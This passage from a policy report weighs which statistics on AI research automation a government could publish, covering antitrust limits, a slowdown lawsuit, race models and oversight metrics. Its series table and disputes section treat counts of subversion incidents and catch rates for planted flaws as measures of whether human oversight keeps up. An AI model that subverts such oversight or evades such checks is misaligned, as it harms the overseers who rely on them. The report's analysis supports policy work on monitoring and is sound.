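If $C=10$, $D=16$, $N=6$ and $\delta=0.95$, the right-hand side is 0.6. This value of $\delta$ is low, which suits an industry with such an uncertain future. The left-hand side is 0.86 with a three-month lag, so a developer does better by holding back, but it falls to 0.54 with a 12-month lag, so the developer does better by breaking away.

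Delaying publication only helps if rivals can't learn of a change at a developer in some other way. A new model release would reveal the change at once, but a developer that keeps its best models for internal use could stay ahead unnoticed for longer. Statistics on spending and computing power are therefore the most likely to help companies coordinate, and officials should delay them more than figures on oversight.

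### The safety zone that American regulators withdrew

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge an exchange of information between rivals by weighing its harm to competition against its benefits. For many years companies could avoid the uncertainty of that judgment by staying inside a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which regulators would not normally challenge an exchange.

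WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), a law firm's account, explains that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) created the safety zone for health care but later applied it more widely. Each condition can be compared with a government series based on four to seven frontier developers:

| Condition of the safety zone | How an AI series would do |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | Passes, since a statistical office would do this |
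| The data are more than three months old | Passes if the office waits slightly more than three months after each quarter ends |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Fails with four developers, and with five if any one leaves |
| No company accounts for more than 25 percent of a statistic, by weight | Simple averages of five or more pass; totals in dollars often fail |
| Nobody can identify the source of a figure | Depends on disclosure checks and on what companies have already announced |

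The 25 percent limit is strict for such a small industry. If five developers account for 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of spending, the total easily passes the p-percent rule that statistical agencies use, but two developers exceed the antitrust limit. In a simple average of five percentages, each company has a weight of 20 percent regardless of size. This is another reason to prefer simple averages for the most important series.

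The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, and the FTC followed that July. According to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*, the department called the old statements "overly permissive" on information sharing. It told companies to look at its recent enforcement actions instead, which the think tank considered inadequate guidance. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that a senior antitrust official said the day before the department's withdrawal that the problem was that companies can now use algorithms to work out rivals' data from pooled, anonymous figures.

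That worry applies strongly to AI developers, who have the best tools for combining a published average with leaks, announcements and estimates.

Nothing as precise has replaced the safety zone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no fixed age for data or number of companies either. Under them, pooled data are less risky when it is hard to trace a figure to one company, and whether data count as old depends on how fast their market moves. By that standard, data on a finished training run would count as old sooner than data on chip orders.

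These limits are a useful caution, although none of them was written for statistics that a government publishes. Officials should keep to the five-company and 25 percent limits for spending and computing power, where coordination is a realistic worry. They could accept data from only three or four companies for the catch rate, because it would be of little use to developers trying to raise prices or hold back research.

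### The slowdown lawsuit and the waiver request

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that these exchanges amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

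The complaint traces the alleged coordination to the July statement by AI companies' employees, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wrote that the government should mediate safety discussions between companies "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

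Officials in Washington have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could coordinate a slowdown. The term "moat-digging" suggests that the administration saw the request as a way to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption.

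Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. The Justice Department, for example, can issue a business review letter stating whether it would be likely to challenge a company's plan. One expert warned that safety benefits should not be weighed against harm to competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety, and lost. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests.

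A properly designed government series would not need a waiver. The law would require developers to send their figures to a statistical office, and they would never send them to one another. The office would choose what to publish and when, and customers would see the results at the same time as rivals. A developer that read the figures and decided on its own to slow down would be doing what the plaintiffs say they accept.

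Companies could still use the series to coordinate. If an executive announced after each release that the company would slow down as long as the industry average stayed below some level, a court might reasonably see the announcements as inviting rivals to coordinate. Agreeing on definitions is risky too, because it requires experts from competing companies to discuss how they use computing power. Officials should consult companies separately where they can, and otherwise run the meetings themselves, keep a record, and limit the discussion to accounting. A business review letter could cover the companies' part in this work.

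Developers could compete less hard because of what they read in a government release, without making any agreement, as the Danish concrete companies did. Antitrust regulators may then have nobody to prosecute, so the statistical office has to prevent this harm when it designs the series. It should ask antitrust officials to review each new figure before its first release.

### Sorting the series

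Officials could put each proposed figure through four questions, in this order:

1. Does it describe prices, contract terms or future plans? If so, withhold it.
2. Could a well-informed rival work out one company's figure closely? If so, use a broader category or a wider band, and withhold the figure if that fails.
3. Would rivals change their spending, hiring or research because of it, or use it to notice that one developer had broken away from the rest? If so, publish it later, once it has lost most of its value to them.
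4. Would it expose a weakness that companies haven't fixed? If so, wait until they have had time to fix it.

If a figure raises none of these problems, the government can publish it about three months after the period ends. The results below are judgements and assume at least five developers.

| Decision | Series | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Compute efficiency | Rivals probably know the trend already |
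| Publish | Catch rate for planted flaws | Of little use for coordination, if it doesn't show which flaws get through |
| Publish | Share of AI-led work | Shows how far automation has gone, but not how to achieve it |
| Publish later | Inference spending compared with salaries; capital share | Could help rivals notice a change in one company's spending |
| Publish later | Subversion incidents, in wide bands | Companies need time to fix weaknesses |
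| Publish later | Internal inference as a share of computing power | Rivals probably can't see it, and it could reveal a large project |
| Publish later | AI use in high-stakes decisions, direction of change only | May reveal strategy |
| Withhold | Prices, discounts and contract terms | Could raise prices, as in Denmark |
| Withhold | Planned training runs and chip orders | Reveals plans and makes coordination easier |
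| Withhold | Detailed accounts of single incidents, unless the company consents | Readers could identify the company |

The share of AI-led work is the hardest statistic to judge. A sharp rise could lead rivals to automate faster. Antitrust law would treat that as ordinary competition, but it might be dangerous for other reasons. If only four developers report, officials should hold back the spending and computing series until a fifth joins.

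## Judging whether publication would intensify a race

Suppose a government reports that AI systems led 30 percent of research at five frontier developers last quarter, up from 18 percent the quarter before. A research director whose company's share is 20 percent learns that the whole field is automating quickly and that the company is below average. The purpose of the release is to show the field's pace. Showing a company that it is behind does the public little good, and it might persuade the director to skip a safety review that slows the company down.

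Removing names hides most of the information about how companies rank, but each company can still learn something about its position by comparing the average with its own figure. To judge whether publication would intensify a race, officials have to ask what each reader would learn that they didn't already believe, and how that reader would respond. Nobody has compared an AI race that had official statistics with one that didn't, so the evidence comes from game theory, a few historical arms races and experiments with prize contests.

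### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $x$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $x-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

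A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety teams choose when none can do better by changing its own choice alone. They started with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Each team then wins with probability $1/n$. If it cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also costs $\varepsilon/n$ in extra disaster risk. The two balance at

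$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses a safety level of $s(x)=x/(en-e+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams take fewer risks. The strongest team always wins, so disaster is likely only when every team is weak.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety $s$. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. The leader is therefore secure at $s=\Delta/e$, or at complete safety if the gap is larger than $e$. When the gap is smaller than $e$, a narrower lead means the leader must take more risk to stay ahead.

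These are the chances of disaster for some illustrative values in their formulas:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 17% | 39% |

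Total ignorance is always safest, but developers already know their own figures, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about rivals raises the danger when capability matters a lot, especially if enmity is high. As $\mu$ grows, the probability that every team is weak falls like $1/\mu^n$, while the probability that the top two are close falls only like $1/\mu$. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, learning about rivals can reduce the danger, because a second team that doesn't much mind losing won't chase a team it knows is ahead.

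The model leaves out a good deal. Teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements, and there is a single winner, whose precautions alone decide the outcome. The model also includes no information about the pace of development, only about teams' rank, which pooled statistics are supposed to hide.

### From two companies to five

Pooling hides companies' ranks less well when there are few companies. Suppose there are only two, with AI leading 30 percent of research at one and 50 percent at the other. If the government publishes the average, 40 percent, each company can double it and subtract its own figure to get its rival's exactly. If that figure is a good guide to capability, publication moves both companies from the second-to-last column of the table to the last.

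In general, a company with figure $x$ that sees an average $M$ for $n$ companies can work out that the others average

$$\frac{nM-x}{n-1}.$$

With five companies, a company at the same 30 percent can work out from the same published average of 40 percent that its four rivals average 42.5. All four might be at 42.5, which would put the company last, or they might be at 95, 40, 20 and 15, which would put it third. The company can't tell whether the gap between the top two, which drives the danger in the model, is zero or 55 points.

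Averaging blurs changes over time in the same way. If the average rises by 4 points while a company's own figure stays the same, and it has only one rival, that rival must have risen by 8. If it has four rivals, they must have gained 20 points between them, but the company can't tell whether each gained 5 or one gained all 20.

This protection, like that of any pooled total, depends on outsiders not knowing the other companies' figures. It also fails if officials publish the best result instead of the average, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its charts, because every company can then see how far it is behind the leader. An early warning issued when any one company accelerates has a similar problem, because the other four know that it isn't about them. Such a warning may still be worthwhile, because the public has a strong interest in knowing about a sudden acceleration, but it would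 provoke rivals more than an average would.

### Luck and the arms races of the Cold War

In the Armstrong model the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If $k_i$ is state $i$'s capability minus its safety level, it wins with probability

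$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. The parameter $m$ is the race's decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time if $m=1$, 65 percent if $m=6$ and 88 percent if $m=20$.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In the case they plot, with $\mu=1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness exceeds about $m=6$. When luck matters, even a state that knows it is close behind gains little by cutting corners on safety, and a state that knows it is far behind may stop competing.

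Nobody has measured $m$ for AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states believe a race is more decisive when they expect research to move quickly. If so, a published jump in automation could convince readers that a small lead will soon decide the race, even if it doesn't indicate who is ahead. More decisive races are generally more dangerous in this model, whatever states know about one another.

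An extension of the model, in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, fits AI better because every developer experiments with its own systems and any of them could have an accident. States take fewer precautions in this version. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and the two contribute equally to safety, the formula gives a chosen safety level 45 percent lower than when only the winner's safety matters.

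Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

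Accurate news of a rival's progress can also intensify a race, as Sputnik did. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority, but the Soviet launch in October 1957 made it urgent. The United States launched a satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

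The four cases can't test the model, because scholars chose them to illustrate it. The missile counts measure how fast a state built missiles but not how carelessly it built them. American production after 1961 also suggests that a race can continue long after the fear behind it turns out to be false. The missile case is still the best reason to think accurate figures would help, and Sputnik is the best reason to doubt that they would.

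### When faster detection breaks an agreement to stop

Companies that want to slow down together each need to know whether the others have slowed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose research risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each can stop for good and keep earning from the technology it already has. If one stops, the other finds out after a random delay. Each also worries that its rival may be a type that never stops.

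In this model, the companies can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more attractive to cheat on a joint stop by racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped.

Their illustrative numbers show how this can go wrong. Take the model's unit of time as a year. Disaster strikes at an average rate of once a year while either company races, and each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. The table gives the expected value of each plan in multiples of current annual profit, calculated from their formulas:

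| Plan | Average detection delay of 4 years | 1 year | 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race past that date until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.77 |
| Stop first, without an agreed date | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With an average publication delay above about 2.3 years, such as four years, each company does better by stopping on the agreed date than by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement can hold. With a delay between about seven months and 2.3 years, such as one year, waiting for proof is better and stopping first isn't worthwhile, so neither company stops. Below about seven months, for example at five months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and a stop is possible again.

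Even then, two companies willing to stop might race forever. Fudenberg and Koh's upper bound on the chance of this is 30 percent at this level of trust, even if each company could instantly detect that the other had stopped.

On these numbers, faster detection destroys the early stop only if each company thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreement breaks down. If both are certain that the other is willing, an average delay of less than 15 years rules out racing forever. Other assumptions would move these limits, but trust seems to matter at least as much as speed. Clark similarly concluded in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown would need both shared information and tools for verifying it.

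In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies pause and resume development. They assume that safety research advances at a steady speed $g$, below the companies' top speed of 1. The companies would like to keep pace with safety research, but each can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a lag $L$. A company that secretly races gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before anyone can respond. If safety research advances at half of top speed and the lag is a year, the lead is six months of progress at top speed.

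Companies race at any monitoring lag if the risk of disaster is low, and they can keep to the safe pace at any lag if it is high. At risks in between, they can keep to the safe pace only if the lag is short enough, and the longest workable lag grows with the risk because racing becomes less tempting. Suppose each company discounts the future at 30 percent a year, its own progress adds to its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress subtracts from them at a rate of 0.25. With $g=0.5$ and a constant risk whenever companies outrun safety, the longest workable lag is about 1.2 years for a disaster rate of 0.15 a year, 4.5 years for 0.2 and 12 years for 0.24.

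Both papers are about observing what a particular rival is doing, which a pooled average can't show. If five developers agree to limit growth in their research computing to 10 percent a year, and the government reports average growth of 10 percent, all five may have complied, or one may have grown by 30 percent and the others by 5. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator such as METR in each company to observe internal models before deployment. Confidential reports to a government could serve a similar purpose. The public release could then include a count, such as "five of five developers kept to the limit", which would support the agreement without revealing anyone's growth rate.

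### What leaderboards do to contestants

In the models, people respond rationally to news about rivals. Contests provide some evidence of how people actually respond. On Kaggle, a website that hosts data prediction contests, teams can usually see one another's scores on a live public leaderboard. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, fitted a model to 57 Kaggle contests and then simulated them without the leaderboard. The contests averaged 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. They estimated that the leaderboard increased submissions by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent.

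To check this without relying on a model, Lemus and Marshall ran 44 student contests and added a leaderboard to a randomly chosen half. The leaderboard again increased both submissions and the best score. In the simulations, submissions increased more when entries cost a lot relative to the prize and when strong teams' scores varied widely, so that the lead changed often. Frontier AI development arguably has both features.

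Other experiments give less reason to expect a strong effect. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) had pairs of people bid for a prize in two stages, with both paying their bids whether they won or lost. Between the stages, players learned their rival's exact bid, who was ahead, or only whether the rival had passed a cutoff. In theory, the type of feedback shouldn't change the total that people bid. People bid too much, but by similar amounts under each type, so Goel and colleagues could not reject that prediction. They also note that another leaderboard experiment, by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, had a result that contrasts with Lemus and Marshall's.

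Averages can hide opposite responses. In the theory behind the bidding experiment, if one player is ahead by 30 percent of the prize's value, each player has a 30 percent chance of bidding nothing more. Players in the lab gave up when far enough behind, though less often than predicted. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* followed 2,775 contestants whom organizers randomly assigned to 755 software contests. When a contest had more entrants, most contestants did worse, but the most skilled did better. Those contestants were responding to extra rivals rather than to news about rivals, but if developers respond similarly, the leading ones are the most likely to speed up.

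Greater effort can also be useful. *Performance feedback in competitive product development* used a model of design contests to estimate that feedback increases the number of high-quality designs, even though it weakens incentives to keep trying. There is less evidence on whether people will take more risks, which is the worry for AI safety. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) notes that many models predict more risk-taking when people compete for prizes than when they are paid for each piece of work. It also cites a trading experiment in which price bubbles were larger when traders received feedback about the best performer in their group.

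The leaderboard studies are a good argument against publishing live rankings of developers, but only weak evidence about a delayed average. Kaggle teams see individual scores immediately, whereas readers of the government statistics would see an average months later. Kaggle teams also differ from AI developers in that they compete for modest prizes, often against hundreds of others, and can't cause a disaster by hurrying.

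### Could accurate figures calm a race?

The argument that publication would calm a race assumes that secrecy leads developers to overestimate their rivals' progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. A developer today might assume that its rivals have automated half of their research. If the government then published an industry average of 25 percent, the developer's managers would have one less reason to hurry.

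Publishing accurate figures would calm people who expected worse and alarm people who expected better. If readers' guesses are right on average, the good and bad surprises should roughly balance, so publication would increase racing overall only if people respond more strongly to bad surprises. The reaction to Sputnik suggests they might.

Officials could also use the developers' confidential guesses, collected to test what rivals already know, to judge whether fears are inflated. If four of five developers guess well above the true figure for several quarters in a row, publishing it will probably calm them. If they guess well below it, officials should expect publication to make them speed up, and might first discuss the figure with the companies' safety staff or delay publication until a safety agreement is in place.

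The choice of figures also affects whether publication intensifies a race. A rising share of AI-led work is evidence to developers that automation is worthwhile, while a falling catch rate for planted flaws is evidence that it is getting more dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher risk of disaster favors restraint. Officials should therefore publish the two figures together, so that nobody sees only the one that encourages speed.

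But bad news about safety doesn't always lead to caution. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, crossing a technological threshold creates a background risk that remains even if everyone stops. Companies then hold back only to the extent that further progress increases the risk. If the risk is already severe and stopping won't reduce it, they have less to lose by continuing. A series that showed how bad things were, but never that precautions helped, could encourage this fatalism. Officials could counter it by showing how much the catch rate improved at companies that added human review, if enough companies did so to hide each one's result.

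### What foreign governments would infer

Pooling protects American companies from one another, but it doesn't prevent comparison between the United States and China. An average for five American developers shows American readers how fast those companies are progressing, but a Chinese official who knows the Chinese figures can also compare them directly and see which country is ahead. A joint average for the two countries wouldn't prevent this, because either government could subtract its own figure to find the other's, as in the two-company example.

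Foreign governments already know a lot, however, because they can test American models, read developers' announcements and use their intelligence services. Beijing can learn more about a leading American developer from Anthropic's published share of AI-led work than it would from an average of five companies. An official series would mainly add comparable definitions and coverage of companies that disclose less, and foreign governments might take it more seriously than a company's marketing.

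Making the statistics more credible could ease a race or intensify it. Khrushchev could exaggerate Soviet missile strength because American officials had no reliable count to check him against. A trustworthy American series would make it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue for more spending by exaggerating the American lead, or for anyone in Washington to do so by understating it. But if the lead is real and growing, credible statistics would also make that alarming news harder to dismiss.

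A government's response to learning that it is behind seems to depend on how hostile the two sides are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the model, a larger gap reduces risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. Officials therefore can't assume that China would relax on learning that it was far behind.

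A trailing government could also try to slow the leader down. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals for holding the United States and China to an agreement through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of ordinary arms programs in which a strong state's decision to launch a preventive war depends more on how soon it thinks its rival will finish than on whether the rival is arming at all. So an official forecast of when American developers will fully automate their research could be far more provocative than a figure for last quarter. The statistical office should publish data only on what has already happened and leave forecasts to others.

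*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that growth in computing power shortens the time a state has to respond to what it learns about a rival. If so, a three-month publication delay that leaves both sides time to negotiate today could leave them almost none in a few years. Governments that have agreed on limits would then need direct, confidential inspection, because they could not wait for quarterly statistics.

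For now, a delayed average from at least five developers would probably tell foreign governments little that they couldn't estimate. Officials can check this before the first release by asking intelligence analysts what range they think Beijing believes American automation falls in. If the true figure is within that range, publishing it is unlikely to change Chinese plans. If it is far above the range, officials should consider publishing a wide band or using a longer lag, and offer to exchange the same figure with China, so that both governments at least learn how they compare at the same time.

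## Judging whether the public learns enough

Suppose AI systems do 20 percent of the research tasks at each of five frontier developers. A year later, they do 70 percent at one developer and still 20 percent at the other four, so the industry average has risen from 20 to 30 percent. A voter who read that figure would probably think all five companies were gradually giving AI more of their research, and wouldn't know that AI now does most of the research tasks at one of them.

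Pooling data protects companies by hiding the differences between them, which are sometimes what the public most needs to know. The public could learn very little from a statistical series even if it kept every company's secrets safe, left competition unharmed and avoided fueling a race.

### Averages, medians and leaders

The average would also be 30 percent if all five companies had risen from 20 to 30. Other summary figures separate the two cases, but each has a drawback:

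| Published figure | At the start | One company jumps to 70 | All five rise to 30 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 | 30 | 30 | The two cases look the same |
| Median | 20 | 20 | 30 | Misses the jump entirely |
| Range | 20 to 20 | 20 to 70 | 30 to 30 | Reveals the highest and lowest companies' exact figures |
| Maximum | 20 | 70 | 30 | Reveals the leader's exact figure and leaves out everyone else |
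| Companies above 50 percent | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Misses any change that doesn't cross the line |

A few extreme values barely change the median, which is why statisticians often prefer it for incomes. In statistics on AI R&D automation, the median could therefore hide a jump at one company, which may be the company that matters. The range and the maximum would show the jump, but publishing either would reveal the leading company's exact figure, break the usual disclosure rules and probably alarm its rivals.

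Publishing the average with a count of companies above a set threshold works better than publishing the average alone. From "30 percent on average, with one company of five above 50", readers would learn that one company had jumped ahead. A rival at 20 percent could work out only that the leader was between 50 and 100 percent, unless it already had good estimates for the other three. Officials would have to set the 50 percent threshold in advance, and the count would still provoke rivals more than the average alone.

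A simple average also gives every company equal weight, however much research it does. If the company that jumped had half of the industry's research computing power, an average weighted by computing power would be 45 percent instead of 30. The weighted figure is riskier to publish because one company dominates it. Officials could calculate it privately and add a warning when it is far above the simple average.

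Real data show a similar gap. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the others were not necessarily slower. A reader who saw only the pooled 1.4 would have learned of a modest acceleration and had no reason to ask whether one company's progress had doubled.

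### Why opposite forecasts fit the same figures

Even a complete set of company figures might not settle whether automation will lead to an explosion in AI capabilities or a plateau. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people on each side could explain away the other side's evidence. For example, models at the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Rapid automation of coding could also be read two ways, as the start of a feedback loop or as a result of coding tasks being unusually easy to define and check.

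An official series would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose the share of AI-led work rises from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 percent over four years, and then only to 83. One analyst might conclude that AI has reached the work it cannot do, while another might conclude that the hardest tasks take longest and that the next models will finish them. Toner and colleagues explain that until a bottleneck appears, it is hard to know whether none exists or research hasn't reached it yet.

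The share can also stay the same while automation advances rapidly. Suppose research consists of 100 kinds of task and AI does 60 of them. A year later, AI does 90 of the original 100, but researchers have found 50 new kinds of task that only people can do. AI now does 90 of 150, which is still 60 percent. Price statisticians account for changes in what people buy by tracking a fixed basket of goods. An AI office could similarly publish the share for a fixed list of tasks (90 percent in this example) alongside the share for current work.

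Automation of the last task that people still do, such as setting the direction of research, is harder to detect in the statistics. Chan and colleagues warn that it could speed up progress enormously but barely change the metrics. Averaging across companies makes the change smaller still. If all five developers are at 95 percent automation and one reaches 100, the average rises to 96. If officials round to the nearest five points to protect the companies, the published figure stays at 95. A count of companies where people still set the research direction would fall from five to four, which readers would notice.

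Evidence about frontier AI development can be hard to interpret as well as confidential. METR saw far more of Anthropic's data than any statistical release would contain, and reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers both remained very unsure how to combine that evidence.

Still, the part that METR could publish changed forecasters' minds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how forecasters at the AI Futures Project revised their expected date for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The most bullish forecaster had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected it in 2027. They were responding to figures for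 one named company that included its unreleased models, so a pooled average would probably have changed their forecasts less.

### Three disputes that figures could narrow

Officials could judge a proposed series by asking which disagreement it would bear on, and what result would count against each side.

| Disputed claim | Series to compare | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
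|---|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up progress as well as producing more code | Share of AI-led work; compute efficiency | Efficiency gains grow as the share rises | The share rises but efficiency improves at its old pace |
| A shortage of computing power will limit the speed-up | Internal inference as a share of computing power; compute efficiency | Companies run many more agents but efficiency gains slow down | Efficiency gains keep growing |
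| Human oversight is keeping up | Catch rate for planted flaws; share of AI-led work | The catch rate holds steady as AI takes on more work | The catch rate falls |

The volume of code is a poor measure of whether AI is speeding up progress. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become from the company's statement that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives a gain of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One alternative raised in discussion of the estimate was that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

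Compute efficiency would be better evidence, but it would not show what caused a speed-up. METR thought AI was responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, as Lorica notes. METR based this judgment on records of training compute and staffing, and on interviews with about 15 employees. A researcher with company-level data could also check whether the developers that automated first were the first to accelerate. Pooling the data across companies would make that comparison impossible, and a quarterly average would supply only 12 data points in three years.

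The argument over computing power shows how a figure can narrow a dispute without ending it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, which increases the total research effort and so produces better AI. More labor might not help if researchers lack the computing power to run more experiments. Because computing power has not prevented a roughly twofold speed-up, Davidson concludes that the strongest versions of this objection are wrong, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. The METR report therefore persuaded Davidson strongly that full automation would come soon, but only moderately that an intelligence explosion would follow. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, read the same report as a reason to pull the emergency brakes almost immediately.

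A statistical series could do most to resolve the dispute over oversight, because that dispute is about what is happening now rather than a forecast. If developers plant similar flaws each quarter and catch fewer of them, oversight is getting worse, whichever theory of AI progress is right.

The series does not cover some other important questions at all. Toner and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether AI that is excellent at AI research would quickly become good at medicine, manufacturing or running a company. The answer depends partly on how much data a system needs to learn a new job and how much slow trial and error the job requires. Companies' records of their own research contain little information about either.

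### What outsiders can already estimate

Official figures are worth collecting only if they add to what people can learn without them, and outsiders can already learn a good deal about released models. Epoch AI, for example, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, without using any confidential data. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

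The index could also provide early warning. In tests on simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Epoch also estimates that the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. An official compute-efficiency series would therefore compete with a credible existing estimate, but it could improve on that estimate by using the companies' own records of training compute. Many developers stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024, according to Chan and colleagues.

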